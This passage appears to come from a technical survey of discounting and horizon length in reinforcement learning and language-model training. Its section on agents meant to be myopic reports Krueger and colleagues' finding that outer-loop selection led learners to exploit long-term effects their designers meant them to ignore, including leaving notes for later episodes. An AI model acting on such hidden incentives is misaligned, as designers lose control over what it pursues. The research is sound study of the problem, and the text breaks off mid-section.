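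Part of this result comes from how they built the reduced problems. They assume that an agent seeing a given observation is equally likely to be in any of the states that produce it, whatever the agent has done before. If every state produces the same observation, every action then seems to lead back to the same situation, so there is nothing to plan for. In the original problem, even an agent that can't tell states apart can influence where it spends its time by always choosing the same action, and an agent with a memory could do better.

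They also trained 150 agents on CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step, up to 500. The agents used five values of γ and three levels of noise in their sensor readings, with ten agents for each combination. Without noise, the highest γ, 0.98, earned the most. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any γ. But the next value below 0.98 was 0.73, so the experiment tested no discount horizon between about four steps and 50.

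A long horizon can also be more valuable when an agent can't fully observe its state, because it may need time to find out what state it is in. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested planners that can give up some reward for information before making a final choice. In one task, the agent runs tests that are 80% accurate to find out which of four conditions a patient has. It loses 1 for each test, earns 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 50 for a wrong one. In another, it inspects four slot-machine arms, losing 0.5 each time, and then pulls one. The best arm gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1.

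One planner maximises reward alone. The other adds a bonus for the uncertainty it expects each test to remove. Both know the rules exactly and track the probability of every hidden state, so neither has a model error that a low γ could make less harmful. The table shows the share of 500 episodes in which each planner chose correctly.

| γ | Diagnosis, reward only | Diagnosis, with bonus | Arms, reward only | Arms, with bonus |
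|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.95 | 88.2% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 90.2% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 97.4% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the bonus brings no clear advantage. When γ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the planner with the bonus goes from about two inspections to five in the arms task, and from about six tests to ten in the diagnosis task. Cooper and Velasquez describe performance in their main text as robust across these four values of γ, but the figures in their appendix contradict this. Their explanation, also in the appendix, is that discounting cuts the horizon below the number of observations the agent needs.

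That explanation is doubtful at γ = 0.95, because ten tests would fit easily within the 20-step discount horizon. The value lost by delaying is a better explanation. An arm that is right 60% of the time is worth 6.4 on average, so putting off the choice by one step reduces its value by 0.32 at γ = 0.95 and by 0.06 at γ = 0.99. A yes-or-no inspection with 80% accuracy can earn a bonus of at most 0.19 in the planner's units, so the bonus can exceed this loss at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95. A discount can therefore stop an agent from gathering information even when the observations would fit well within its discount horizon, if each extra one brings only a small gain.

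Choosing correctly more often also doesn't necessarily bring much more reward. In the diagnosis task at γ = 0.99, the planner with the bonus was right seven percentage points more often than the planner without it, but its average reward was only slightly higher (−1.56 against −1.65) because it ran about four more tests, which reduced its reward. In the arms task, the planner with the bonus earned 6.23 and the other earned 5.53.

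### What γ means in policy-gradient code

The CartPole agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. In such methods, the γ in the settings file can misstate what training optimises. If an episode starts at step 0, the gradient of its expected discounted return, which tells the program how to adjust the policy π, is

E[ Σ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The sum runs over the steps t of the episode. The discount enters this formula twice. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the return from step t onward, which discounts later rewards relative to step t. The factor γᵗ then gives less weight to later decisions. Common implementations keep the discount inside Q and leave out γᵗ.

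There is a practical reason for this. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would count for 0.7% as much as one at the start, so the network would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. As in Naik and colleagues' objection to discounting, the weighting of states matters because a neural network shares its parameters between states. If the policy could set its action separately in every state, the weighting would not affect which policy is best.

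Suppose a small change to one parameter raises the value of a decision at step 0 by 1 and lowers the value of a decision at step 100 by 2. With γ = 0.99, the full formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.366, or about +0.27, so training should make the change. Without the factor γᵗ, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the program makes the opposite change.

The shortened update therefore isn't the gradient of the discounted return from the start, and because Q still discounts, it isn't the gradient of the undiscounted return either. Varying γ in such code changes how far ahead rewards count in evaluating each decision, while early and late decisions keep equal weight. Such experiments are still informative about horizons, but a result at γ = 0.98 doesn't show what an exact maximiser of the return discounted at 0.98 would do.

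### Agents that learn several horizons at once

A designer can also avoid choosing a single γ. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues built an agent with one neural network that has a separate output for each of several discount factors. Each output learns by ordinary Q-learning with its own γ. A weighted sum of the outputs approximates the value under hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbolic discount function is a weighted average of exponential ones.

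The approximation caps γ because learning becomes unstable when γ is very close to 1. The agent therefore still has a finite horizon, set by the highest γ, beyond which the combined curve falls like an exponential again. With k = 0.05 and a cap of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away would get less than a ten-thousandth of a percent of its full weight, compared with 2% under the true hyperbola.

Fedus and colleagues tested it first in Pathworld, where the agent chooses once between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die at any step before it collects the reward. The true value of path i is then i/(1 + 0.05i²).

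When the agent used the right distribution, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single exponential discount. The agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path, but it overvalued that path and would undervalue long ones. For example, a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 1.67, but discounting at γ = 0.975 gives 0.80.

The advantage was smaller when the hyperbolic agent's assumptions were wrong. Its error rose to 0.493 when it assumed a mean hazard twice the true one, and to 0.814 when it assumed half the true one. When the environment drew hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.266 of the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Pathworld allows only one decision, at the start, so it can't reveal preference reversals.

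Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, and the result beat plain Rainbow on 14 of 19 Atari video games. A second version learned the same set of values but chose its moves using a single γ. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The gain came from learning several horizons at once rather than from acting hyperbolically, probably because the extra predictions gave the shared network more to learn from. The benefit also depended on the rest of the agent. In a further test on ten games, the extra horizons worked badly with Rainbow's method of replaying its most surprising experiences more often, and performance fell on four of the games.

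More recent work lets the agent learn how much weight to give each horizon. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, first trained agents with ten discount factors on three grid tasks and scored them without a discount.

| Task | Longest episode (steps) | Discount horizons that did best (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 scattered rewards | 5,000 | 16 to 32 |
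| Reach a goal and avoid lava | 2,500 | 32 to 512 |
| Collect a large reward before it vanishes, then eight small ones | 6,250 | 128, with 32 and 64 close behind |

The best horizon was a small fraction of the longest episode in every task, even though the score counted all rewards equally. In the first task, an agent that keeps heading for the nearest reward will eventually collect them all, so it has little need to weigh distant ones. When Samiei and colleagues spread the rewards more widely, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps. Making the rewards rarer also favoured longer horizons.

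The adaptive agent keeps a separate table of values for each of the ten discount factors and acts on a weighted average of them. A small network sets the weights in each state, and it learns to choose weights that make the average satisfy the Bellman equation with γ = 1 as closely as possible. In each of ten independent runs, the agent performed the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each.

The agent scored between 36 and 40 points in each task, about as much as with the best single discount factor. In the first two tasks, it usually gave most of the weight to horizons that had also done well on their own. The results of the third task were less clear. The agent always learned to reach the large reward, worth 36 points, but often missed some of the small ones. It settled on a horizon of 32, 64 or 128 steps in only four runs, and in five it gave more weight to worse horizons.

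When the task changed, the experimenters also helped the agent by restarting its exploration and setting a learning rate they had chosen for the new task, which in effect signalled the change. They did not compare the agent's method with others that adjust γ during training.

If all ten tables were exact, the one with γ = 1 would satisfy the undiscounted Bellman equation, and the network could always give it all the weight. The agent can therefore prefer a shorter horizon only because its undiscounted estimates are poor. A low γ helped in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues for the same reason. This suggests that with enough training the preferred horizon should lengthen, whatever the task.

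### An "effective horizon" that measures difficulty

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" to mean roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it estimates the value of what follows by playing at random. This meaning is unrelated to discounting, and the paper sets γ = 1 throughout.

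The definition rests on a simple learning procedure. To choose its first action, the agent tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays to the end with random moves, and it repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and then chooses the second action in the same way. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps of experience. The effective horizon is

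H = k + log_A(m),

where m is just large enough for the procedure to find an optimal policy at least half the time, and k is whichever value makes H smallest. The total experience needed is then T²·Aᴴ.

Two tasks, each with two actions and 20 steps, show how much H can vary. In the first, a single sequence of 20 moves opens a lock and earns a reward of 1. After the right first move, random play opens the lock about once in 524,000 attempts, so the agent has to play a very large number of games and H is close to 20. In the second, the agent earns a point for each correct move until its first mistake, but receives the total only at the end. A correct first move always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns none, so one random game per action is enough to tell them apart and H is 1.

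Both tasks give the reward at the end of the episode and have a credit assignment length of 20 steps. They differ in whether a good early move still leads to reward when the agent chooses its later moves carelessly.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether H predicts real training, using 155 tasks without randomness from Atari, the Procgen video games and the MiniGrid mazes, some of them shortened. They computed every state and transition in each task, and the largest had tens of millions of states. In 104 of the tasks, the action that is best when all later moves are random is also best for a perfect player. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

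They then compared the amount of experience predicted from H with the amount that PPO and DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, needed. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. A bound based on how many steps of reward the agent has to take into account, which is close to the credit assignment length, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. The prediction from H was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, while the other bound was off by a factor of about 100,000. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while a worst-case estimate is about 10²⁵.

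H was less reliable at predicting the effect of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. Across 77 reshaped mazes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The rival bound had a higher correlation for DQN, at 0.70. Computing H also requires a complete table of the task, which is rarely available, and H does not account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues restricted this study to tasks without randomness. Lefebvre and Durand later suggested that accounting for incomplete observation might improve on the study's results.

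## Experiments with memory and longer actions in small agents

A low γ makes learning steadier but gives late rewards little weight, and a high γ does the reverse. Some researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by giving the agent another way to connect an early action with a late reward. One approach uses the agent's memory to pass the reward back to the early action, and another lets the agent learn from longer stretches of action at a time.

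### Temporal Value Transport

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built tasks with three phases. In the first phase, the agent can do something useful but gets no reward for it. It then usually spends 30 seconds collecting apples for reward. In the last phase, it can earn a final reward if it did the useful thing at the start. In Key-to-Door, for example, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the last one.

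The agent acts 15 times per second, so the 30-second apple phase lasts 450 steps. With γ = 0.96, the discount horizon is 25 steps, or 1.67 seconds, and a reward that comes after the apple phase is discounted to about a hundred-millionth of its value. An agent that learns only from this discounted return has practically no incentive to pick up the key.

With γ = 1, the final reward and every apple keep their full weight. In the hardest version of one task, the total reward from apples has a variance of 630 (a standard deviation of about 25 points), while the final reward is worth 10. It is therefore hard to tell from a single episode whether an early action helped. Even an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 2.5 points from the apples alone. Hung and colleagues show that when this variance is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learning update is inversely proportional to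 it.

Their method, Temporal Value Transport, keeps the discount and adds a shortcut:

1. At every step, the agent stores a compressed record of its situation in an external memory.
2. Later, when it predicts future reward and chooses actions, it searches the memory for relevant records. Each search has a strength, and it divides its attention among the records.
3. If the strength rises above a threshold, the training program creates a splice, which links the time of reading to the times when the agent wrote those records.
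4. The program takes the value that the agent predicts just after reading and multiplies it by a transport factor and by the share of attention on each record. It adds the result to the reward at the step when the agent wrote that record.
5. The agent then learns from the altered rewards in the usual way.

Suppose the agent predicts a value of 10 in front of the door, and half its attention is on the moment when it picked up the key. With a transport factor of 0.9, that moment receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. Ordinary discounting at γ = 0.96 would have given it about a ten-millionth of a point. The program leaves out records from the last 1/(1 − γ) steps because the discounted return already covers them.

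The method depends on the agent first picking up the key by chance in a few episodes. The agent then learns to check its memory for the key when it reaches the door, because having the key predicts the reward. These checks create splices, which reward picking up the key.

In Active Visual Match, the agent has to find a coloured square in a two-room maze and then, after a phase of collecting apples, choose the matching colour from four options. When apples were worth five points each, only the agent with value transport learned to look for the square. Without value transport, the same agent (γ = 0.96) scored about 4.5, slightly better than guessing, because it sometimes saw the square by accident.

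The rewards from apples made the task harder, as did the delay. Agents without transport solved it when the apples were worth nothing and γ was close enough to 1. When each apple was worth one point, an agent with γ = 0.998 began to learn, but slowly. In Key-to-Door, an agent with γ = 1 and no external memory also succeeded when the reward from apples varied little.

The passive version of the matching task starts with the agent already facing the coloured square. Here the agent with γ = 0.96 succeeded without transport, even when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds. It only had to remember the colour, because its choice in the last room came shortly before the reward. In the active version, it also needed an incentive to go and find the colour.

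Value transport also worked across two gaps in a row. In a five-phase task, the agent needed a key to open a door, and behind the door it saw the colour it would have to match later. It learned both early steps, while the comparison agents performed at chance in the final phase. In another task, it learned to touch all three objects in the first room to find out which would be worth collecting later. Without transport, the agent touched about one.

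The method changes what the agent is trained to maximise. After training on Active Visual Match, the agent's value estimates in the first phase were higher than the discounted reward it later received, because they included the transported value. This suits a designer who cares about the final reward, but it can also reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if an agent will earn 10 at the end whatever it does, and it happens to recall a painting it saw in the first room, the method could add up to 9 to the reward for looking at the painting. The agent might then learn to give up an immediate reward of 5 to look at it.

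Hung and colleagues looked for this harm in tasks that ordinary discounted learning should handle well. The agent did about as well with transport as without it on many of them and slightly worse on one, so false splices did little harm in these tasks.

### Synthetic Returns

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in value transport. It passes back the whole predicted value without working out how much of it a particular past event explains. It also needs the early event and the later recall to be in the same batch of consecutive steps during training, which is difficult when the delay is very long.

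Their agent learns to explain each reward as a sum:

reward now ≈ b(current state) + g(current state) × [c(state 1) + c(state 2) + … + c(previous state)]

Here b is the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself, and c is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, lets the past count only where it matters, such as at the door. Once the agent has learned c, it receives a multiple of c(s), the synthetic return, as extra reward as soon as it enters state s. If having the key adds 5 to the reward at the door, c should be about 5 for the state in which the agent picks up the key, so the agent gets its bonus immediately.

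The delay doesn't appear in this formula. To show this, Raposo and colleagues set the discount factor to zero for the step between the agent's last move and the reward, so that ordinary learning could not pass the reward back to earlier moves. The agent with synthetic returns still learned to visit the state that triggered the reward, but the standard agent did not.

In another game, the agent tries to catch 20 falling balls and learns its score only at the end. With γ = 0.90, the agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps. The standard agent did best with γ = 0.99 but caught only 13 on average after 200 million steps.

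The Atari game Skiing also delays its penalties for missed gates until the end. An agent using synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the best run of Agent57, the previous record holder, took 43.5 billion. These figures come from the best runs, and the results varied considerably between runs and settings. The agent worked best when it ignored the game's own rewards and learned only from the synthetic ones.

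The method learns which states predict a reward, which may not be the states that cause it. If the agent always walks through the same doorway before picking up the key, both states predict the reward equally well, and nothing in the method determines which one gets the credit. The gate also assumes that the past matters at only one later state, and the method does not account for how often that state occurs.

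### Long memory without long credit assignment

Both methods combine a memory with a special rule for assigning credit. Ni and colleagues tested whether a better memory is enough without such a rule. They compared two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and transformers, in the Passive and Active T-Mazes described earlier. An LSTM compresses the past into a summary it updates at every step, whereas a transformer can refer directly to any earlier observation within its window.

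In the Passive T-Maze, which tests only memory, transformer agents succeeded at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, where the agent must first step away from the corridor to read the clue, both kinds failed at 250 steps.

The transformer could remember a clue for 1,500 steps in the passive maze, so forgetting can't explain its failure. The agents also reached the junction at the end of the corridor, so poor exploration doesn't explain it either. The remaining difficulty is learning that the first step was useful. Ni and colleagues note that the credit assignment length is also the number of one-step value updates needed to carry this information back to that step.

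Transformers did better than LSTMs at credit assignment over around 100 steps, and adding layers helped up to about that length. But no version solved the long active mazes, and four layers were no better than two.

Toy tasks are useful for this kind of comparison because the designer can change one requirement and keep the others fixed. In a game like Key-to-Door, an agent could fail because it forgot the key, never found it or didn't connect it with the reward, and the two mazes separate these explanations.

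But success in a toy task may not carry over to even a slightly richer one. Ni and colleagues also built a version of the passive colour-matching task in which the agent sees a grid of pixels and collects apples on the way. At long delays, transformers stayed close to the one-third success rate of an agent with no memory. The final reward was a small part of the total at those delays, so the agents had little incentive to learn to remember the colour.

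Ni and colleagues also used small networks, trained from scratch for at most ten million steps. A large language model may already have learned from its training text to read the instructions before setting off, and the maze experiments don't measure how much that would help.

### Visible paths as memory

An agent may need less memory of its own if its surroundings preserve traces of the past. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent observed something else earlier. For example, a folded page corner can show a reader that she has reached that page before.

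The paper's Artifact Reduction Theorem shows that if a history of m observations includes an artifact, we can shorten the history to m − 1 observations without losing any information about the next observation, because the artifact already implies the one we remove. With several artifacts that refer to different past observations, we can remove more.

The theorem is about predicting the next observation, whereas the experiments measure how large an agent must be to learn a task. The agent has to find a goal that gives a reward of 1 in a 13 × 13 grid, and it sees only an image of its immediate surroundings. The simplest agents estimate the value of each move as a weighted sum of pixels, using between 16 and 576 weights per move.

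When the image showed the shortest path to the goal, an agent with 16 weights per move earned more reward than an agent with 64 and no visible path. The agent with 64 was a weak baseline, because without a path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. The researchers had also drawn the path themselves to show the agent where to go, whereas a memory would show it where it had been.

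Some of the benefit came just from making places easier to tell apart. With a randomly drawn path or a few geometric landmarks, an agent with 256 weights did at least as well as one with 400 weights and no markings.

In a further experiment, closer to real external memory, the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved. An agent with 256 weights and its own trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one, although it received no reward for leaving the trail. The evidence was weaker for agents with 400 weights.

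### More data or a shorter horizon

If long-horizon learning fails because the agent has too little experience, more data should help. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded behaviour and can't try actions itself. The researchers recorded up to a billion steps, instead of the usual million, for each of four simulated robot tasks. The tasks were arranging eight cubes, solving button puzzles of two sizes and steering a humanoid robot through a large maze. With γ = 0.999, the discount horizon was 1,000 steps.

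One standard method, SAC+BC, updates its values one step at a time and keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour. On the puzzle with 20 buttons, its success rate was 17% with a million recorded steps and 16% with a billion. It usually solved one of the five test goals and never the other four. Park and colleagues also tried larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, and five times as much training. These changes helped on some tasks, but the method still failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Standard methods generally did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the kind of data used was adequate.

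Park and colleagues attribute the failure partly to errors that build up along a chain of estimates. In one-step learning, the agent adjusts each value towards its estimate for the next state, so it copies any error in that estimate and may add one of its own. If every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total after 4,096 steps is about 41. If each update covers 64 steps and adds the same error, the chain has only 64 updates and the total is 0.64. A γ below 1 would limit the build-up to 0.01/(1 − γ) but also reduce the weight of the distant reward.

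They tested this on a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose the correct action in every state and one mistake sends it back to the start. They used γ = 1, so discounting could not cause any failure. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, Q-learning with one-step updates got worse faster than Q-learning with 64-step updates. The one-step and 64-step estimates agreed with their neighbours about equally well, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, with larger errors in states further from the goal.

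Park and colleagues then built SHARSA, a method that shortens both the chain of estimates and the task the policy has to learn. It has three parts:

- A high-level policy learns from the recordings to propose where the robot should be 50 steps later, or 25 in the puzzles.
- A value function compares 32 proposals and picks the best. It learns from whole segments, by adding up the discounted rewards over n steps and then adding γⁿ times the estimated value of the state at the end.
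- A low-level policy imitates the recorded actions that lead to the chosen state.

With 50-step segments, information from a reward 1,000 steps away reaches the start in only 20 updates. Horizon reduction, as Park and colleagues call it, makes learning easier in the same way as options do, without changing the discount horizon.

The table shows success rates after training on a billion recorded steps. Double SHARSA also uses a value function to choose the low-level actions.

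| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC+BC with updates over n steps | Chain of value estimates | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Two-level imitation | Policy's task | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | Both | 21% | 96% | 71% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16% | 98% | 72% |

The two kinds of shortening help with different tasks. Longer value updates accounted for most of the improvement in the puzzles, while the cubes required a two-level policy. In the maze, with ten million recorded steps, longer updates raised the success rate of SAC+BC from 25% to 82%. A standard method that doesn't use one-step value updates reached 84%, which fits the explanation that errors build up along the chain of updates.

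Shortening the horizon did not make every task solvable. With eight cubes, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% to 21% when the dataset grew from 100 million to a billion steps, and nearly all its successes with the larger dataset were on one of the five goals. Park and colleagues also made the tasks easier by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and by using test goals that didn't require them to generalise far beyond the recordings.

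### When shorter segments hide the best policy

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove that a learner restricted to fixed-length segments can be unable to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. They give three small examples.

In the first, the agent chooses left or right at the start and then passes through a long series of states with no further choices. At the end, it gets a reward of 1 if it chose left and nothing if it chose right. If every training segment begins after the choice and stops before the reward, the segments look the same whichever way the agent went, so it cannot learn from them that left is better, however many it sees.

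In the second example, the agent can be greedy or patient at each of H + 1 steps. Each greedy action earns 1, but even one brings a large penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, an always-greedy agent earns 11 before the penalty and −89 in total, while an always-patient agent earns 0. A learner that counts only the first 11 rewards will act greedily.

The third example has two separate paths, but the learner's description of the states makes them look identical until after the segments end.

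Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. This requires any policy with a lower total return than the best one to produce visibly different segments.

The paper's definition of horizon reduction includes methods like SHARSA, but its second example doesn't apply to SHARSA directly. SHARSA adds an estimate of the final state's value to the rewards in each segment, so it can account for what happens after the segment ends. If the final state shows whether the agent has been greedy, the penalty for greed can pass back to earlier segments, and the agent can learn that patience is better. If the state doesn't show this, one-step Q-learning would fail too, because the agent lacks the memory it needs. The proof therefore mainly shows the risk of leaving information out of the recorded segments and state descriptions.

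Longer updates can also undervalue good actions. When a method scores the first action of a 50-step segment by everything that happened in the segment, a good first action followed by 49 poor ones will look bad. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short segments. Double SHARSA relies on this assumption less because it can choose better low-level actions than the recordings typically contain.

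### Agents that were meant to be myopic

So far the difficulty has been getting agents to respond to distant rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) instead wanted learners to ignore the later effects of their actions, but found that some training methods made them respond to those effects anyway.

The test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its future self. Suppose a selfish action earns 1 now, while an investing action earns nothing now but adds 3 to the reward at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should always be selfish, because that earns 1 more at the current step whatever it did before. But over 100 steps, constant selfishness earns 100 and constant investing earns 297.

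Krueger and colleagues trained learners with population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the better ones. The outer loop compares rewards over many steps, so in the example it would favour a learner that invests. Some learners learned to invest, although their inner training counted only the immediate reward. Selection by average score can likewise favour agents that leave notes for later episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed the test in some cases.

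One counterexample in a toy task is enough to show that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic agent, but it can't show how often agents with γ = 0 are non-myopic in larger systems, where the later effects of an action may be weaker or harder to exploit. To find out, we would need to know what the outer loop selects for and whether a learner's actions affect its own later scores.

Krueger and colleagues removed the incentive by regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of investing then goes to whichever learner comes next, so investing no longer improves a learner's own score. With this change, the learners passed the test and took the selfish action.

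## Language-model agents: discounts in training, memory and planning aids

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To train it by reinforcement learning, researchers treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. Usually the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training software for language models sets γ = 1, and that researchers rarely try other values.

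### Why γ is usually 1

A language model's response always ends, either with an end marker or at a length limit, so the total reward is finite without a discount. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for leaving the discount factor γ at 1.

A discount would also weight a single final reward oddly, based only on how much text is still to come. If a reward R comes T tokens after a given token, the return at that token is γᵀR.

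| Tokens until the reward | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically nothing |

Unlike the robot at the fork, which could take a small early reward instead of a large late one, a model with one reward at the end can get it earlier only by finishing sooner. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and can answer in 500 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or in 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. With γ = 0.9999 per token, the expected discounted reward is 0.76 for the short answer and 0.74 for the long one, so the model should write the short one. The long answer is better only if γ is above about 0.99992.

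Some training methods also have no natural place for a per-token discount. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of that answer. The first token of a 10,000-token answer therefore gets as much credit as the last, despite being further from the reward. This is crude, since many of those tokens made no difference.

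### A discount that shortens answers

If a discount favours short answers, a designer can use it to reduce computing costs. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on mathematics problems. Their analysis starts from the fact that a correct answer of τ tokens earns γ^(τ−1) and a wrong answer earns nothing. Write ε for 1 − γ. When ε times the length is small, (1 − ε)^(τ−1) is close to 1 − ε(τ − 1), and averaging over answers gives

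expected discounted reward ≈ p · [1 − ε(L − 1)],

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of the correct answers. The error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², with H the maximum length.

With p = 0.9, L = 500 and γ = 0.9999, the formula gives about 0.855. Cutting 100 tokens from the correct answers then adds about as much as raising the success rate by one percentage point. With γ = 0.99999, one percentage point is equivalent to about 1,000 tokens. For answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the error is at most 0.021 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 2.1, which is too large to be useful because the reward never exceeds 1.

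As γ approaches 1, the length term becomes too small to outweigh any difference in success, so it only decides between policies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers. The proof only covers a finite set of policies, and a network that picks tokens at random can represent infinitely many. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the result to the trained model, which always picks its most likely token.

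They conclude that answers can get shorter without losing accuracy, up to a threshold that depends on the model and the questions. They also derive a general lower bound on the discount factor γ, but it depends on the number of possible texts, so for a language model it is extremely close to 1. In practice, they lower γ by trial and error until training accuracy starts to fall.

The formula leaves out the length of wrong answers because they earn no reward whether they take 50 tokens or 2,000. A discount therefore gives the model no incentive to stop early on a question it can't answer, whereas a fixed penalty per token would give it one.

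In training, Ayoub and colleagues used the reward

γᴷ × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K counts only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

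GRPO can make even a tiny discount matter. If a model writes four correct, well-formatted answers with 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens, their rewards at γ = 0.9999 range from 0.990 to 0.961. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the shortest answer gets about +1.34 and the longest about −1.34. At γ = 0.99999 the differences between rewards are about ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the normalised values are almost the same. On questions that the model always gets right, the pressure to be brief is therefore nearly independent of γ. γ matters more when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because it then determines how much reward a correct answer loses by being long.

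The table compares models trained with and without the discount. MATH and OLYMPIAD contain harder problems than GSM8K, and AIME 2025 is an exam from a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
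| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

On GSM8K, answers became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, with almost no change in accuracy. The seemingly large rise on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers out of 30.

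The equal accuracy is partly a result of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. From the discounted runs that at least matched the undiscounted run in training, they reported the one with the shortest answers. The test used other problems, so this choice did not guarantee equal accuracy there, but the scores mostly held up. The results show that a good γ exists for each model, but not that a designer can choose it in advance. In separate runs with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the answers and eventually reduced accuracy too.

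These answers are also short. To keep the length penalty the same, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens in a task would need a γ about a hundred times closer to 1 than a model that writes 500.

### A discount that undervalues early reasoning

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, lowered γ in a different way and got a much worse result. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning, then trained it with PPO. They discounted each token's return by its distance from the end, with separate discount factors for the correctness reward and for a penalty on repeated phrases. In the table, the penalty's discount factor stays at 0.99 while the correctness reward's varies.

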